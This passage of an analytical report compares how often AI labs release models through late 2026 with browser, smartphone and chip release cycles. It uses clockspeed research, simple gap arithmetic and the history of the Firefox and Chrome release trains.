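# AI release pace compared with browsers, smartphones and chips

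## How can release pace be compared across industries?

Release pace, the rate at which firms bring out new versions of their products, varies widely even within the technology industry. Browser makers ship a new numbered version every few weeks. Phone makers release a new flagship phone about once a year. Designers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI, introduce a new generation every year or two. AI labs now release new models every few weeks, which many observers take as a sign of an unusually intense race.

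The pace of AI releases means little without a baseline. Browsers, smartphones and chips are natural comparisons because they have long release records, but a release doesn't represent the same amount of work or change in each industry. A browser version can consist of a few changes that most users never notice, while a GPU generation takes years of design work. A new AI model can be trained from scratch or can be last quarter's model with some further training, and it's hard to tell which from its name.

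### What counts as a release

A release, broadly defined, is any version of a product that a firm makes available to its customers. The smallest kind is a patch, which mainly repairs faults. A point release improves an existing generation, and firms often mark it with a change after the decimal point, such as from 4.0 to 4.1. A new generation has a new underlying design, such as a new chip architecture or a newly trained base model (the network produced by the first and largest stage of an AI model's training, before the lab refines it for use).

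Firms choose their own version numbers, and no outside rule ties those numbers to the amount of work behind a release. For example, two software firms could make the same twelve improvements in a year. If one ships an improvement every month, numbered 1 to 12, and the other ships them all in December as version 2, the first firm has twelve times as many launches, although both sets of customers end the year with the same product. The first firm's customers do benefit from getting most of the improvements sooner, but the launch count overstates that advantage.

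Release counts are most misleading when firms sell many products at once. The fashion chain Zara launches some 11,000 new products a year, according to *A Multidimensional Conceptualization of Environmental Velocity* (McCarthy, Lawrence and colleagues, 2010). That is about thirty a day, but a garment typically takes five weeks to get from design to shop.

Even within a single firm, the measured release pace depends on whether one counts products or the platforms beneath them. *The Art of Continuous Change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997) studied business units in the computer industry, including a maker of portable computers it calls Cruising. Cruising replaced each product after about four quarters and the underlying platform after about eight, so its pace appears about twice as fast if one counts products rather than platforms.

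A fair comparison has to include smaller releases, because buyers and investors value them, but count them separately from generations. *The Supply Chain and New Products*, a study of carmakers and their suppliers in Brazil, cites earlier work by Chaney and colleagues (1991) on how share prices in 23 industries responded to product announcements. It gives the average excess return over three days as 0.74 percent for wholly new products and 0.41 percent for updates, a little more than half as much.

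### One firm's interval and the industry's gap

The release interval is the number of days between one firm's successive releases in the same product line. The industry gap is the number of days between successive releases by any firm in the industry. News coverage reflects the industry gap because it reports launches from every firm. But the gap can be short even if each firm releases infrequently, as long as there are many firms.

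The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that an industry has N firms and that each one releases every T days. Over a long period of W days each firm makes W/T releases, so the industry makes NW/T. The average gap is the length of the period divided by the number of releases:

W ÷ (NW/T) = T/N

When firms release products at different rates, the industry's release rate is the sum of theirs. The average gap between releases across the industry, G, is therefore given by 1/G = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …, where each T is one firm's average time between releases.

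In a hypothetical industry of two firms that each release every 120 days, the average gap between launches is 60 days. If two more firms enter and release at the same interval, the gap falls to 30 days and the number of launches per year doubles from about six to about twelve, even though each firm's pace is unchanged. The table compares this case with others that lead to the same gap.

| Invented industry | Average interval per firm | Average industry gap |
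|---|---|---|
| Two firms, each releasing every 120 days | 120 days | 60 days |
| Four firms, each releasing every 120 days | 120 days | 30 days |
| Two firms, each releasing every 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Two firms at 120 days and four at 240 days | 200 days | 30 days |

In the last row, the entrants are slow, so the average firm takes longer between releases than at the start, yet the gap between launches across all firms has still halved. A launch every 30 days could therefore come from many slow firms or two fast ones.

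The same division applies within a firm, so the interval is defined for one product line. A lab that updates each of its three model lines every 180 days will announce something every 60 days on average. Fine (1996), in *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design*, noted a similar effect in film. Disney seemed to aim for one big animated children's film a year, while a major studio as a whole might produce dozens of new products in the same time.

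### Four things to measure

A useful comparison between industries needs to cover the time between releases, how that time has changed, how regular the releases are, and how much each one improves the product.

The time between new products is the most obvious measure, but it depends on definitions. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) puts the average at 5.6 years for Douglas, 6.2 for Boeing and 8.0 for Fokker. The Boeing figure agrees well with Fine's rough count of slightly under two major Boeing launches per decade. McCarthy and colleagues, however, place aircraft among the industries in which new products arrive every ten to twenty years. The industry is slow by either estimate, but the shortest and longest intervals differ by a factor of more than three, which would make a comparison with another industry uncertain.

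Changes in release intervals matter because a 90-day interval has a different significance if it was a year long a decade ago than if it was already 90 days. According to *Beating the Clock* (1999), the life of a PC model had shrunk to about three months by 1999. Fine suggested that a young industry may start fast, in a burst of discovery, and slow down as it matures, or that a slow industry may speed up after an innovation or an increase in competition. A young industry with short release intervals could therefore slow down later without any agreement between rivals to do so.

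Industries can be similarly fast but differ in how regularly they improve. Fine took his example from Timothy Sturgeon, who observed that semiconductors and circuit boards were both reasonably fast industries. Microprocessors improved at a steady rate, in line with Moore's law (the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip). Circuit boards changed slowly until surface-mount technology, a new way of attaching components, arrived, and then they improved in a burst. An average over the whole period would not show this difference, and an average can also hide clustering. If four firms with 120-day intervals spread their launches evenly, the gaps are all 30 days. If they launch on days 0, 2, 4 and 6 of each cycle, the gaps are 2, 2, 2 and 114 days, and the average is still 30. A firm's release cadence consists of length, change and regularity together.

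Comparisons of release pace should also account for improvement per release, because more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Twelve monthly gains of 5 percent compound to about 80 percent over a year, so a firm that ships them progresses as far as a firm that ships one yearly product with an 80 percent gain. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) analyzes commercial products, such as those with a recorded memory clock rate, and derives a frontier from the 99th percentile of each year's products. It treats the size of each advance in that frontier and the time since the previous advance as separate variables. A launch that leaves the frontier unchanged adds nothing on such a measure.

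Improvements also have to matter to the buyer. In *Speeding High-Tech Producer, Meet the Balking Customer*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the writer recalls buying a Honda Civic and an IBM personal computer for about the same price in the mid-1980s. Both makers later released a series of "new and improved" versions, but owning and replacing the two products were very different experiences.

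### Clockspeed

Management researchers use the term "clockspeed" for the rate at which an industry's products, processes and market conditions change. Fine, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced it in his 1996 essay and proposed several ways to measure it. Product clockspeed is the rate of new product introductions or the interval between generations. Process clockspeed is measured by how soon capital equipment becomes obsolete, and organisational clockspeed by how often firms change their structure.

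He illustrated the idea by comparing factories. Intel, he wrote, spent about a billion dollars on a chip plant and expected it to be essentially obsolete in four years, while Ford expected an engine or assembly plant that cost the same to still earn significant cash after twenty years. Intel had to recover its money quickly to pay for the next generation of plants, which put pressure on the pace of its products.

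Fine developed the argument in his book *Clockspeed* (1998), which recommends studying "industrial fruit flies". Geneticists study fruit flies because their generations are short, and Fine thought that managers in slow industries could learn from internet services, personal computers and multimedia entertainment for the same reason. His framework ranks industries from fast to slow, in the order infotainment, microchips, cars, aircraft and mineral extraction in the slides for MIT Sloan's course *Value Chain Strategy*. According to the slides, clockspeed also rises toward the final customer. Website developers move faster than PC makers, PC makers faster than chipmakers, and chipmakers faster than their equipment suppliers. If this pattern holds, a browser should have a shorter release interval than a processor whether or not browser makers compete harder.

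Fine's early essay argued from examples, while Mendelson and Pillai (1999) provided statistical evidence. They used data from the electronics industry to build and validate a single clockspeed metric from demand-side and supply-side factors. After controlling for product complexity and other influences, they found that firms in faster segments developed products in less time, stabilised production sooner and reorganised more often. *The Supply Chain and New Products* reports that ordinary regressions linked higher clockspeed to these shorter development and ramp-up times, and to shorter intervals between product redesigns.

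This is decent evidence that a firm's release interval partly reflects its surroundings, but it comes from one industry at the fast end of the scale. It also doesn't show whether an industry's speed causes its firms to move quickly or results from it. Mendelson and Pillai hold that clockspeed sets the pace of firms' internal operations. *The Evolution of Collective Strategy Frames in High- and Low-Velocity Industries* (Nadkarni and Narayanan, 2007) argues nearly the reverse, that firms create their industry's speed by acting on shared assumptions about how it works. On that view, an industry could release quickly because everyone in it believes they must. Explaining frequent releases by a fast clockspeed is also circular if clockspeed is measured by the release interval.

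McCarthy and colleagues object to assigning an industry a single speed. They separate the pace of change in technology, products, demand, regulation and competition. In fashion, for example, products turn over rapidly while the relevant regulation changes slowly. One study that ignored such differences classed biotechnology as a high-velocity industry, although its products took ten to twenty years to develop. The MIT slides similarly describe mobile phones as combining handsets that change quickly with transmission standards that change slowly, on which the handsets depend.

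The distinction between products and competition matters most for AI because the two correspond to T and N in the formula for the industry gap. McCarthy and colleagues suggest measuring competitive change by changes in the number and size of firms, and product change by the number of new products in a given period. But the number of new products also rises when firms enter, so a count for the whole industry mixes the two dimensions unless one divides it by the number of firms.

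### Time pacing and event pacing

Clockspeed describes how fast an industry moves, but not how a firm chooses the date of a particular launch. A firm using time pacing releases at intervals fixed in advance, while one using event pacing releases in response to events such as a rival's launch or a technical success. *Pacing Strategic Change* (Gersick, 1994) found both in one venture-backed start-up, which reoriented its strategy at time-based milestones and took other actions when the right event occurred. Intel is a standard example of time pacing, cited in *The Optimal Pace of Product Updates* (Druehl, Schmidt and Souza, 2004). Browser release trains are a strict form of time pacing, in which each version ships on a fixed date with whatever features are ready.

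Brown and Eisenhardt used about 55 interviews to compare three business units whose product development went well with three whose development went badly. The successful three all kept to predictable intervals: 24 months for the core product at a software firm with the pseudonym Midas, 18 months at Titan, and 12 and 24 months at Cruising. None of the other three did. At one of them, Wanderer, a senior executive changed the plan in response to industry events, and projects stopped, restarted and usually reached the market late.

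Midas once broke its rhythm by inserting an extra product between two scheduled ones to meet a competitive threat. The extra product tied up so many people that the core product fell behind schedule. Developers and salespeople became confused about how the products differed, and sales of the core product suffered. The managers vowed never to do it again.

Six cases cannot prove that time pacing works better. Brown and Eisenhardt left the three middling units of their larger study out of the main comparison, and they judged success partly by whether projects ran on schedule, which favours firms with schedules. The later financial results are a more independent measure, and they also favour time pacing. Revenue growth at Titan rose from 30 to 50 percent, while NewWave, one of the weaker three, lost money. In a mathematical model in *New-Product Strategy and Industry Clockspeed*, time pacing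 also performs well relative to the optimal policy.

A firm with a fixed release schedule may still be under heavy pressure from rivals. Managers at Cruising were considering cutting the interval between releases to nine months to pick up the pace against competitors. Had they done so, competition would have shortened every later interval without determining the date of any one launch.

The distinction matters most when two launches fall close together and observers take the later one as a reply. Suppose one lab releases a model on Monday and a rival releases one on Thursday. The rival did not develop its model in three days, so at most it moved the release date of a model it already had. If the rival has released a model every 120 days for two years and Thursday was 120 days after its last release, Monday's launch does not explain the timing. If Thursday was only 85 days after, a reaction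 is more plausible, though a training run that finished early would look the same from outside.

Coincidence accounts for many such pairs. If four firms each launch every 120 days and choose their dates independently, the chance that at least one of the other three launches within seven days after any given launch is 1 − (113/120)³, or about 17 percent. With eight firms it is about 34 percent. The entry of four more firms is therefore enough to double the number of apparent replies per launch, and because there are also twice as many launches, the total roughly quadruples.

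Firms may also respond to the same outside conditions. *Product Cycle and the Industry Cycle* (Lianos and Sloev, 2026) cites earlier research in which new-product introductions respond strongly to demand. Four firms that aim for the same holiday season will launch in the same few weeks even if none watches the others. Brown and Eisenhardt suggest that regular product cycles may fall into step with market cycles over time, a process they call entrainment. A cluster of launches is evidence that firms reacted to each other only to the extent that they departed from the dates they would otherwise have kept. Outsiders can estimate those dates only for firms that have released products fairly regularly.

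## How often do AI labs release new models?

AI labs typically release a new top model every two to six months, with smaller or cheaper models in between. Since mid-2025, OpenAI has released a new model in its main GPT line every 58 days on average, and Anthropic has released a new Claude Opus model every 70 days. Google's largest Gemini models have come out less often, about every four months if updates count and every six if they don't. Together, seven leading labs released a new model about every eight days in the first half of 2026.

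### Three labs since 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of language models released between February 2023 and 13 August 2026, with their release dates and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding) into one measure of general ability. Epoch estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and the highest score in the table is 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

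The intervals below come from Epoch's dates up to August 2026 and from announcements after that, including OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

| Product line | First and last release | Intervals in days | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main GPT line | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025) to GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov 2026) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 58 |
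| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4 (22 May 2025) to Opus 5.5 (22 Sep 2026) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 70 |
| Google, top Gemini models with updates | Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 Mar 2025) to Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct 2026) | 36, 30, 166, 93, 236 | 112 |
| Google, the same without updates | as above | 232, 93, 236 | 187 |

OpenAI's first seven intervals are all whole numbers of weeks because it launched each of those models on a Thursday, so a difference of a few days between two intervals means little. OpenAI has not sped up steadily. The four intervals after the 98-day wait for GPT-5.1 averaged 40 days, but the three since April 2026 averaged 69. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

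OpenAI's average also depends on whether to count GPT-5.3 Codex, which was a coding model rather than a general one. Without it, the intervals of 56 and 28 days on either side become a single interval of 84 days, and the mean rises from 58 days to 67.

Anthropic's Opus releases sped up. The first three intervals between releases averaged 86 days, and the last four averaged 57. Opus 5.5 arrived 60 days after Opus 5. It was Anthropic's first release since the company called for "pacing the frontier", so that call had not yet lengthened the interval.

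Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro twice within ten weeks of its launch and kept the name both times, which explains the two rows in the table. The last interval counts Gemini 4 Argon as the successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon lacks the "Pro" label of its predecessors, but this seems the right choice because Google introduced it as its latest frontier model.

### What a single product line leaves out

Labs now sell several models at once, so the interval between releases in one line leaves out their other models. In the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). If both count, the average interval over that period falls from 75 days to 25.

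The same model name can refer to different positions in a lab's range over time. Sol was the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, but since GPT-6, Astra has been the strongest and Sol the cheaper model for everyday work. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. From July 2026 onward, the intervals between Sol releases would therefore differ from those between releases of the strongest model.

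Anthropic's range changed even more. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model that outscored every Opus model on the ECI. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, therefore calls Opus the "once-flagship" line. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Fable 5.1 came out a few weeks before Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). (Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, for approved organisations.) Fable releases were about 77 days apart on average. Counting Fable and Opus together, Anthropic launched a model every 33 days on average between Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5.2 in November.

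One of the omitted models became Google's best. Google released no new Pro model between February and October 2026, but it released three versions of Gemini Flash, its faster and cheaper line. The intervals between Flash models fell from 153 days to 63 and then 23. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, scores 157 on the ECI, above the 155 of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The intervals of one to three months in the table are mostly between point releases. Each lab releases a new whole-number version about once a year. OpenAI took 392 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic took 428 from Opus 4 to Opus 5, and Google took 329 from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Version numbers are only a rough guide to whether a lab trained a new base model, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra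 debuts* (2026).

A model's release date can depend on which stage of its launch is counted. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI launched the model to customers in its Daybreak programme on 3 September and began to extend it to Business and Pro subscribers a day later. Google's launch was more spread out. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the company's new model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and announced general availability on 13 October. The wait since Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore either 223 or 236 days.

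The gap between a model's announcement and its availability is sometimes long enough to change the order of a lab's releases. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months apart. o3 therefore came days after its predecessor, o1, if models are dated by announcement, but four months after it if they are dated by availability.

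### The gap across the industry

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter article from July, has the best-documented count of the time between releases across the industry. It lists 67 flagship releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. It excludes image and video models and counts models that a lab launched on the same day as a single release. The mean time between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to 16 July.

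Segreto found much longer gaps at individual labs. Anthropic's average was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while OpenAI's was 103, 52 and 35. These gaps are still about half as long as those for the Opus and main GPT lines, because his "flagship" category is broad. Epoch's dates reproduce his 55 and 29 days for Anthropic only if one counts every Claude model in the table, including the small Haiku 4.5. His finding that the leading labs release about monthly therefore applies to their whole range of language models.

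Segreto projects that the industry gap between releases would reach one day around 2029 if it kept halving, but doubts this will happen because part of the recent fall came from a one-time change. Labs stopped saving improvements for a large annual release and began shipping them in smaller steps. A further halving would need another cause, such as faster training.

A wider count suggests that the gap between releases is already shrinking more slowly. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, covers 223 language models from ten labs. The average gap was 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. The 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026 imply a gap of 3.9 days and an annual release rate only about 12 percent higher than in 2025. Tunguz, a venture investor who used data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis,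 found no trend in the major labs' monthly releases since November 2025.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) was an attempt to test business professor Ethan Mollick's suggestion that AI-assisted research was already speeding up OpenAI and Anthropic. Up to June 2026, it counts 13 major releases by Anthropic, 11 by OpenAI, 8 by Google, 7 by Meta and 5 by DeepSeek. Over the last four quarters, Anthropic released 6 models, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2 and Meta none, or one every 21 days across the five labs. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while the other three labs showed no sustained increase.

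The exact SwiftAlerts figures are less reliable than that contrast. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, but its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also describes DeepSeek as keeping a steady quarterly pace, although two releases a year is half that rate.

The type of average also affects the result. Segreto's and Keenable's yearly figures are means, and releases in 2024 were heavily clustered. A few long gaps can raise a mean a great deal but hardly affect a median. For example, Epoch's table lists 16 releases in 2024 from Segreto's seven labs that beat the same lab's previous best ECI score. They include a gap of 50 days in the autumn, followed by four launches between 11 and 26 December. The mean gap between the 16 releases is 20 days, and the median is 14.

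| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, seven labs, mean | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable, ten labs, mean | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Epoch's table, labs' own records, mean | – | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Epoch's table, labs' own records, median | – | 14 | 8 | 7 |

On the list of labs' own records, the mean fell from 20 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and the median fell from 14 to 8. But a list this short is sensitive to single entries. Leaving xAI's Grok-2 out of the 2024 list raises the median from 14 days to 16.5, though it raises the mean only from 20 to 21.5.

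### How much of the fall comes from entry

Segreto attributes the short gap between releases across the industry largely to new labs entering the field. He is clearly right about why the gap is short. By the T/N arithmetic, a gap of eight days requires several labs when none releases more often than about once a month. But on his own figures, entry explains less of the fall in the gap since 2024.

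He counts 12 releases in 2024 and 23 in the first 197 days of 2026, or about 43 a year. OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days to 35, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 29. The two labs, both active throughout, together added about 16 releases a year, slightly more than half of the total increase of about 31. If only these two labs had kept their 2024 pace, the industry's average gap in 2026 would have been about 14 days instead of 8.

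The result changes if we exclude smaller models and count only releases that beat a lab's own record on the ECI. The last column of the table below converts the number of releases in the 225 days up to 13 August 2026 to a yearly rate.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 13 August | 2026, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
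| Meta | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.9 |
| xAI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Moonshot | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4.9 |
| All seven | 16 | 24 | 21 | 34 |

By this count, OpenAI has not sped up since 2024 and Google barely has, but the total has still doubled. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had three such releases between them in 2024, account for nearly two-thirds of the increase, and OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about a fifth. This probably overstates the role of new entrants somewhat, because Epoch's table has no xAI model from before December 2024. The count also understates OpenAI's recent activity because it excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of the previous model.

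The two calculations are compatible. OpenAI and Anthropic release models much more often than in 2024, but much of the increase comes from models below the top of their range. Most of the growth in releases that raise a lab's own best score came from labs that had few or no such releases two years earlier.

The entry of new labs also increased the number with a model near the top. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed six labs with models above 50 on its Intelligence Index. xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot had all launched new models between 8 and 16 July. For most of the period since late 2022, only one or two labs at a time had models at the frontier.

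### Labs that slowed down

Meta is the clearest case of a lab that slowed down. Between April 2024 and April 2025, it released a new version of its Llama models every 88 days on average. Its next model in Epoch's table after Llama 4, in April 2025, is Muse Spark, released a year and three days later on 8 April 2026. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.1 after 92 days and Muse Spark 1.2 after another 27.

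Segreto and SwiftAlerts both report that Meta released no frontier model after Llama 4, but Epoch's table lists a later Meta model, Muse Spark. It scored 153 on the ECI, 20 points above Llama 4 and only two below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a definition of "frontier" that excludes it would be strict.

An average of the gaps between releases can also hide a long pause, because the time since a lab's latest model isn't included until the next one comes out. If Meta had stopped releasing models for good in April 2025, its average gap would have stayed at 88 days. Annual counts avoid this problem because a year without releases counts as zero.

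DeepSeek paused too. It took 144 days to follow V3.2 with V4-Pro in April 2026, longer than any of its intervals in 2025.

Google intended to release models and updates almost monthly, partly to counter Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, but releases at the top of its range slowed. When it launched only Flash models in July 2026, Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) remarked that the company "almost looked quiet" beside those rivals. Gemini 4 was still in pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, and Google's largest model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached general availability only in October. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the launch as coming after "months of delays" and a leadership shake-up.

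### How long models stay at the top

A record-setting release is a model that scores higher on the ECI than every model before it. The time between such releases is a useful check on raw counts, since labs cannot shorten it by launching more small models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. The median for the 17 leaders after GPT-4, up to June 2026, was about seven weeks.

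Most of that change happened in 2024, and leads have not become steadily shorter since then. The shortest on Epoch's dates was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which lasted 16 days before o3 took the lead in the spring of 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro led for 49 days and GPT-5.5 Pro for 47. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June and still held it 65 days later, when Epoch's table ends. In Keenable's report, which uses a different index with 27 record-setters, the average of the last five gaps between leaders also fell and then rose, from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later and 28 by July 2026.

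New models also set records more often than the lead passes from one company to another. Of the 17 changes at the top between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 in Epoch's newer table, eight were from one OpenAI model to another. From 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, four OpenAI models held the record in succession, so OpenAI led for 180 days without interruption. The median model held the record for seven weeks, but OpenAI held it for 1,020 of the 1,183 days in the whole period, or 86 percent.

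Some records are too close to be certain. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro, for example, overtook GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. If Epoch required a clear difference, several leads would last longer. Tunguz counted only steps of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis index and found a median of about three and a half months between them, twice Epoch's figure for all record-setters.

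Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, which can change the ranking. In its study of time at the top, GPT-5.5 Pro still leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but in the newer table Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. The newer table also dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later, which would extend o1's lead from 98 days to 104.

The choice of index can matter more than these revisions. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led another well-known ranking for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it. Opus 4.8 never led the ECI, because GPT-5.5 Pro was already four points ahead.

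## How did Chrome and Firefox come to release every few weeks?

Chrome and Firefox each release a new numbered version every two weeks, about four times as often as OpenAI releases a model in its main GPT line. In early 2010, a new version of Chrome took about three months and a new version of Firefox took a year or more. Google put Chrome on a fixed six-week schedule in 2010, and Mozilla did the same with Firefox in 2011. Both have shortened the interval twice since then.

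| Start of new schedule | Browser | Old interval | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2010 | Chrome | about 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| August 2011 | Firefox | about a year | 6 weeks |
| Early 2020 | Firefox | 6 to 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Third quarter of 2021 | Chrome | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 27 August 2026 (planned date) | Microsoft Edge | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 September 2026 | Firefox | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
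| 8 September 2026 | Chrome | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

### Six-week releases

Google announced its six-week release cycle on 22 July 2010 in *Release Early, Release Often* (2010), on the blog of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Under the old system, Google had three bad options when a feature was unfinished near the deadline: have engineers rush or work overtime, delay the whole release, or switch the feature off until the next version about three months later. The shorter cycle made the last option much more acceptable, because a late feature would wait only six weeks. Google compared the new schedule to trains leaving Grand Central Station on time. One of its three stated goals was to take pressure off engineers, though an outsider might expect doubling the release rate to add pressure.

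Early in 2011, Mozilla drafted a roadmap for shipping Firefox 4, 5, 6 and 7 that year. It called for smaller releases at regular intervals and listed old assumptions that Mozilla would have to reconsider. Two of these assumptions were that new versions must keep working with existing add-ons (small programs, often by outside developers, that extend the browser) and that Mozilla must keep fixing faults in old versions. Those two items led to most of the later complaints.

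Mozilla sped up Firefox's releases at least partly because of rivalry with Chrome. OStatic's *Mozilla Announces Plans for Rapid-fire Firefox Releases* (2011) called the plan a response to Google "without a doubt". Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues say more cautiously in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* that Mozilla acted partly to compete with Chrome's fast releases, which were eroding Firefox's user base. Mozilla's roadmap mentions a newly competitive market but not Chrome's schedule.

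Mozilla outdid its plan and shipped six versions in 2011 instead of four. Khomh and colleagues list the dates.

| Versions | Release date of the later version | Interval in days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 to 4 | 22 March 2011 | 425 |
| 4 to 5 | 21 June 2011 | 91 |
| 5 to 6 | 16 August 2011 | 56 |
| 6 to 7 | 27 September 2011 | 42 |
| 7 to 8 | 8 November 2011 | 42 |
| 8 to 9 | 20 December 2011 | 42 |

The interval between Firefox releases fell by 90 percent within a year, but Mozilla's developers did not become ten times as fast. Each version still took more than six weeks to go from first code to release.

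### How the release train works

Mozilla's release train had four channels, each a separate edition of the browser that anyone could install. Developers added new features to the first, Nightly, as soon as they had working code. Every six weeks, Mozilla copied Nightly into the second channel, Aurora, and disabled any feature that needed more work. After six weeks of testing and repairs, the version moved to the third, Beta, with only the features that managers had scheduled for the coming release. Six weeks later, it went out to all users through the fourth channel. A disabled feature could join the next version. Mozilla could still issue an urgent security fix at any time.

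Each channel was meant to have about ten times as many users as the one before: 100,000 on Nightly, 1 million on Aurora, 10 million on Beta and more than 100 million on the final release. Larger audiences help expose rare faults. A crash that affects one user in a million would probably go unnoticed on Nightly, but about ten Beta users would hit it before the final release.

The figures for the test channels were hopes, as Softpedia (2011) reported when Aurora launched in April 2011. According to Mozilla's *Dawn project or the end of Aurora* (2017), Aurora never attracted its intended audience, so the release train's first test stage was weaker in practice than its design suggests.

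Johnathan Nightingale, then Firefox's director of engineering, explained the timing in Mozilla's *Every Six Weeks*. Each version had six weeks of development followed by twelve weeks of stabilisation, the testing and repair in Aurora and Beta. A feature therefore reached users 12 to 18 weeks after developers added it, depending on when in the six weeks they finished. But most engineers could start on the next version before stabilisation ended. The table shows three successive versions.

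| Version | Development | Aurora | Beta | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | weeks 1–6 | weeks 7–12 | weeks 13–18 | end of week 18 |
| B | weeks 7–12 | weeks 13–18 | weeks 19–24 | end of week 24 |
| C | weeks 13–18 | weeks 19–24 | weeks 25–30 | end of week 30 |

Each version takes 18 weeks to prepare, but a new one comes out every six weeks because work on the versions overlaps. If work on versions A, B and C starts six weeks apart, then in weeks 13 to 18 developers are writing C, testers are using A and B, and the public is using the version before A. The number of versions in preparation is the time each one takes divided by the interval between releases, or 18 ÷ 6 = 3. A firm can therefore release more often even if each version takes just as long, as long as it can work on more versions at once.

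The overlap also explains the 91 days before Firefox 5. Aurora and Beta were empty when the system started, so nothing could be released until the first version had passed through both. Nightingale wrote that many people had wrongly concluded that Mozilla was moving to a three-month cycle. He expected the next version six weeks after Firefox 5, but it took eight. The intervals then settled at exactly 42 days.

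In 2017, Mozilla removed Aurora so that new code could reach users six to eight weeks sooner, but it kept the same interval between releases. Nightingale had written that new work did not go into Aurora or Beta, but by then teams were using Aurora to finish features. Developers were also "uplifting" 400 to 600 patches to Aurora, which meant adding them after the version had left Nightly. Mozilla wanted to reduce that number.

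### What the version numbers meant

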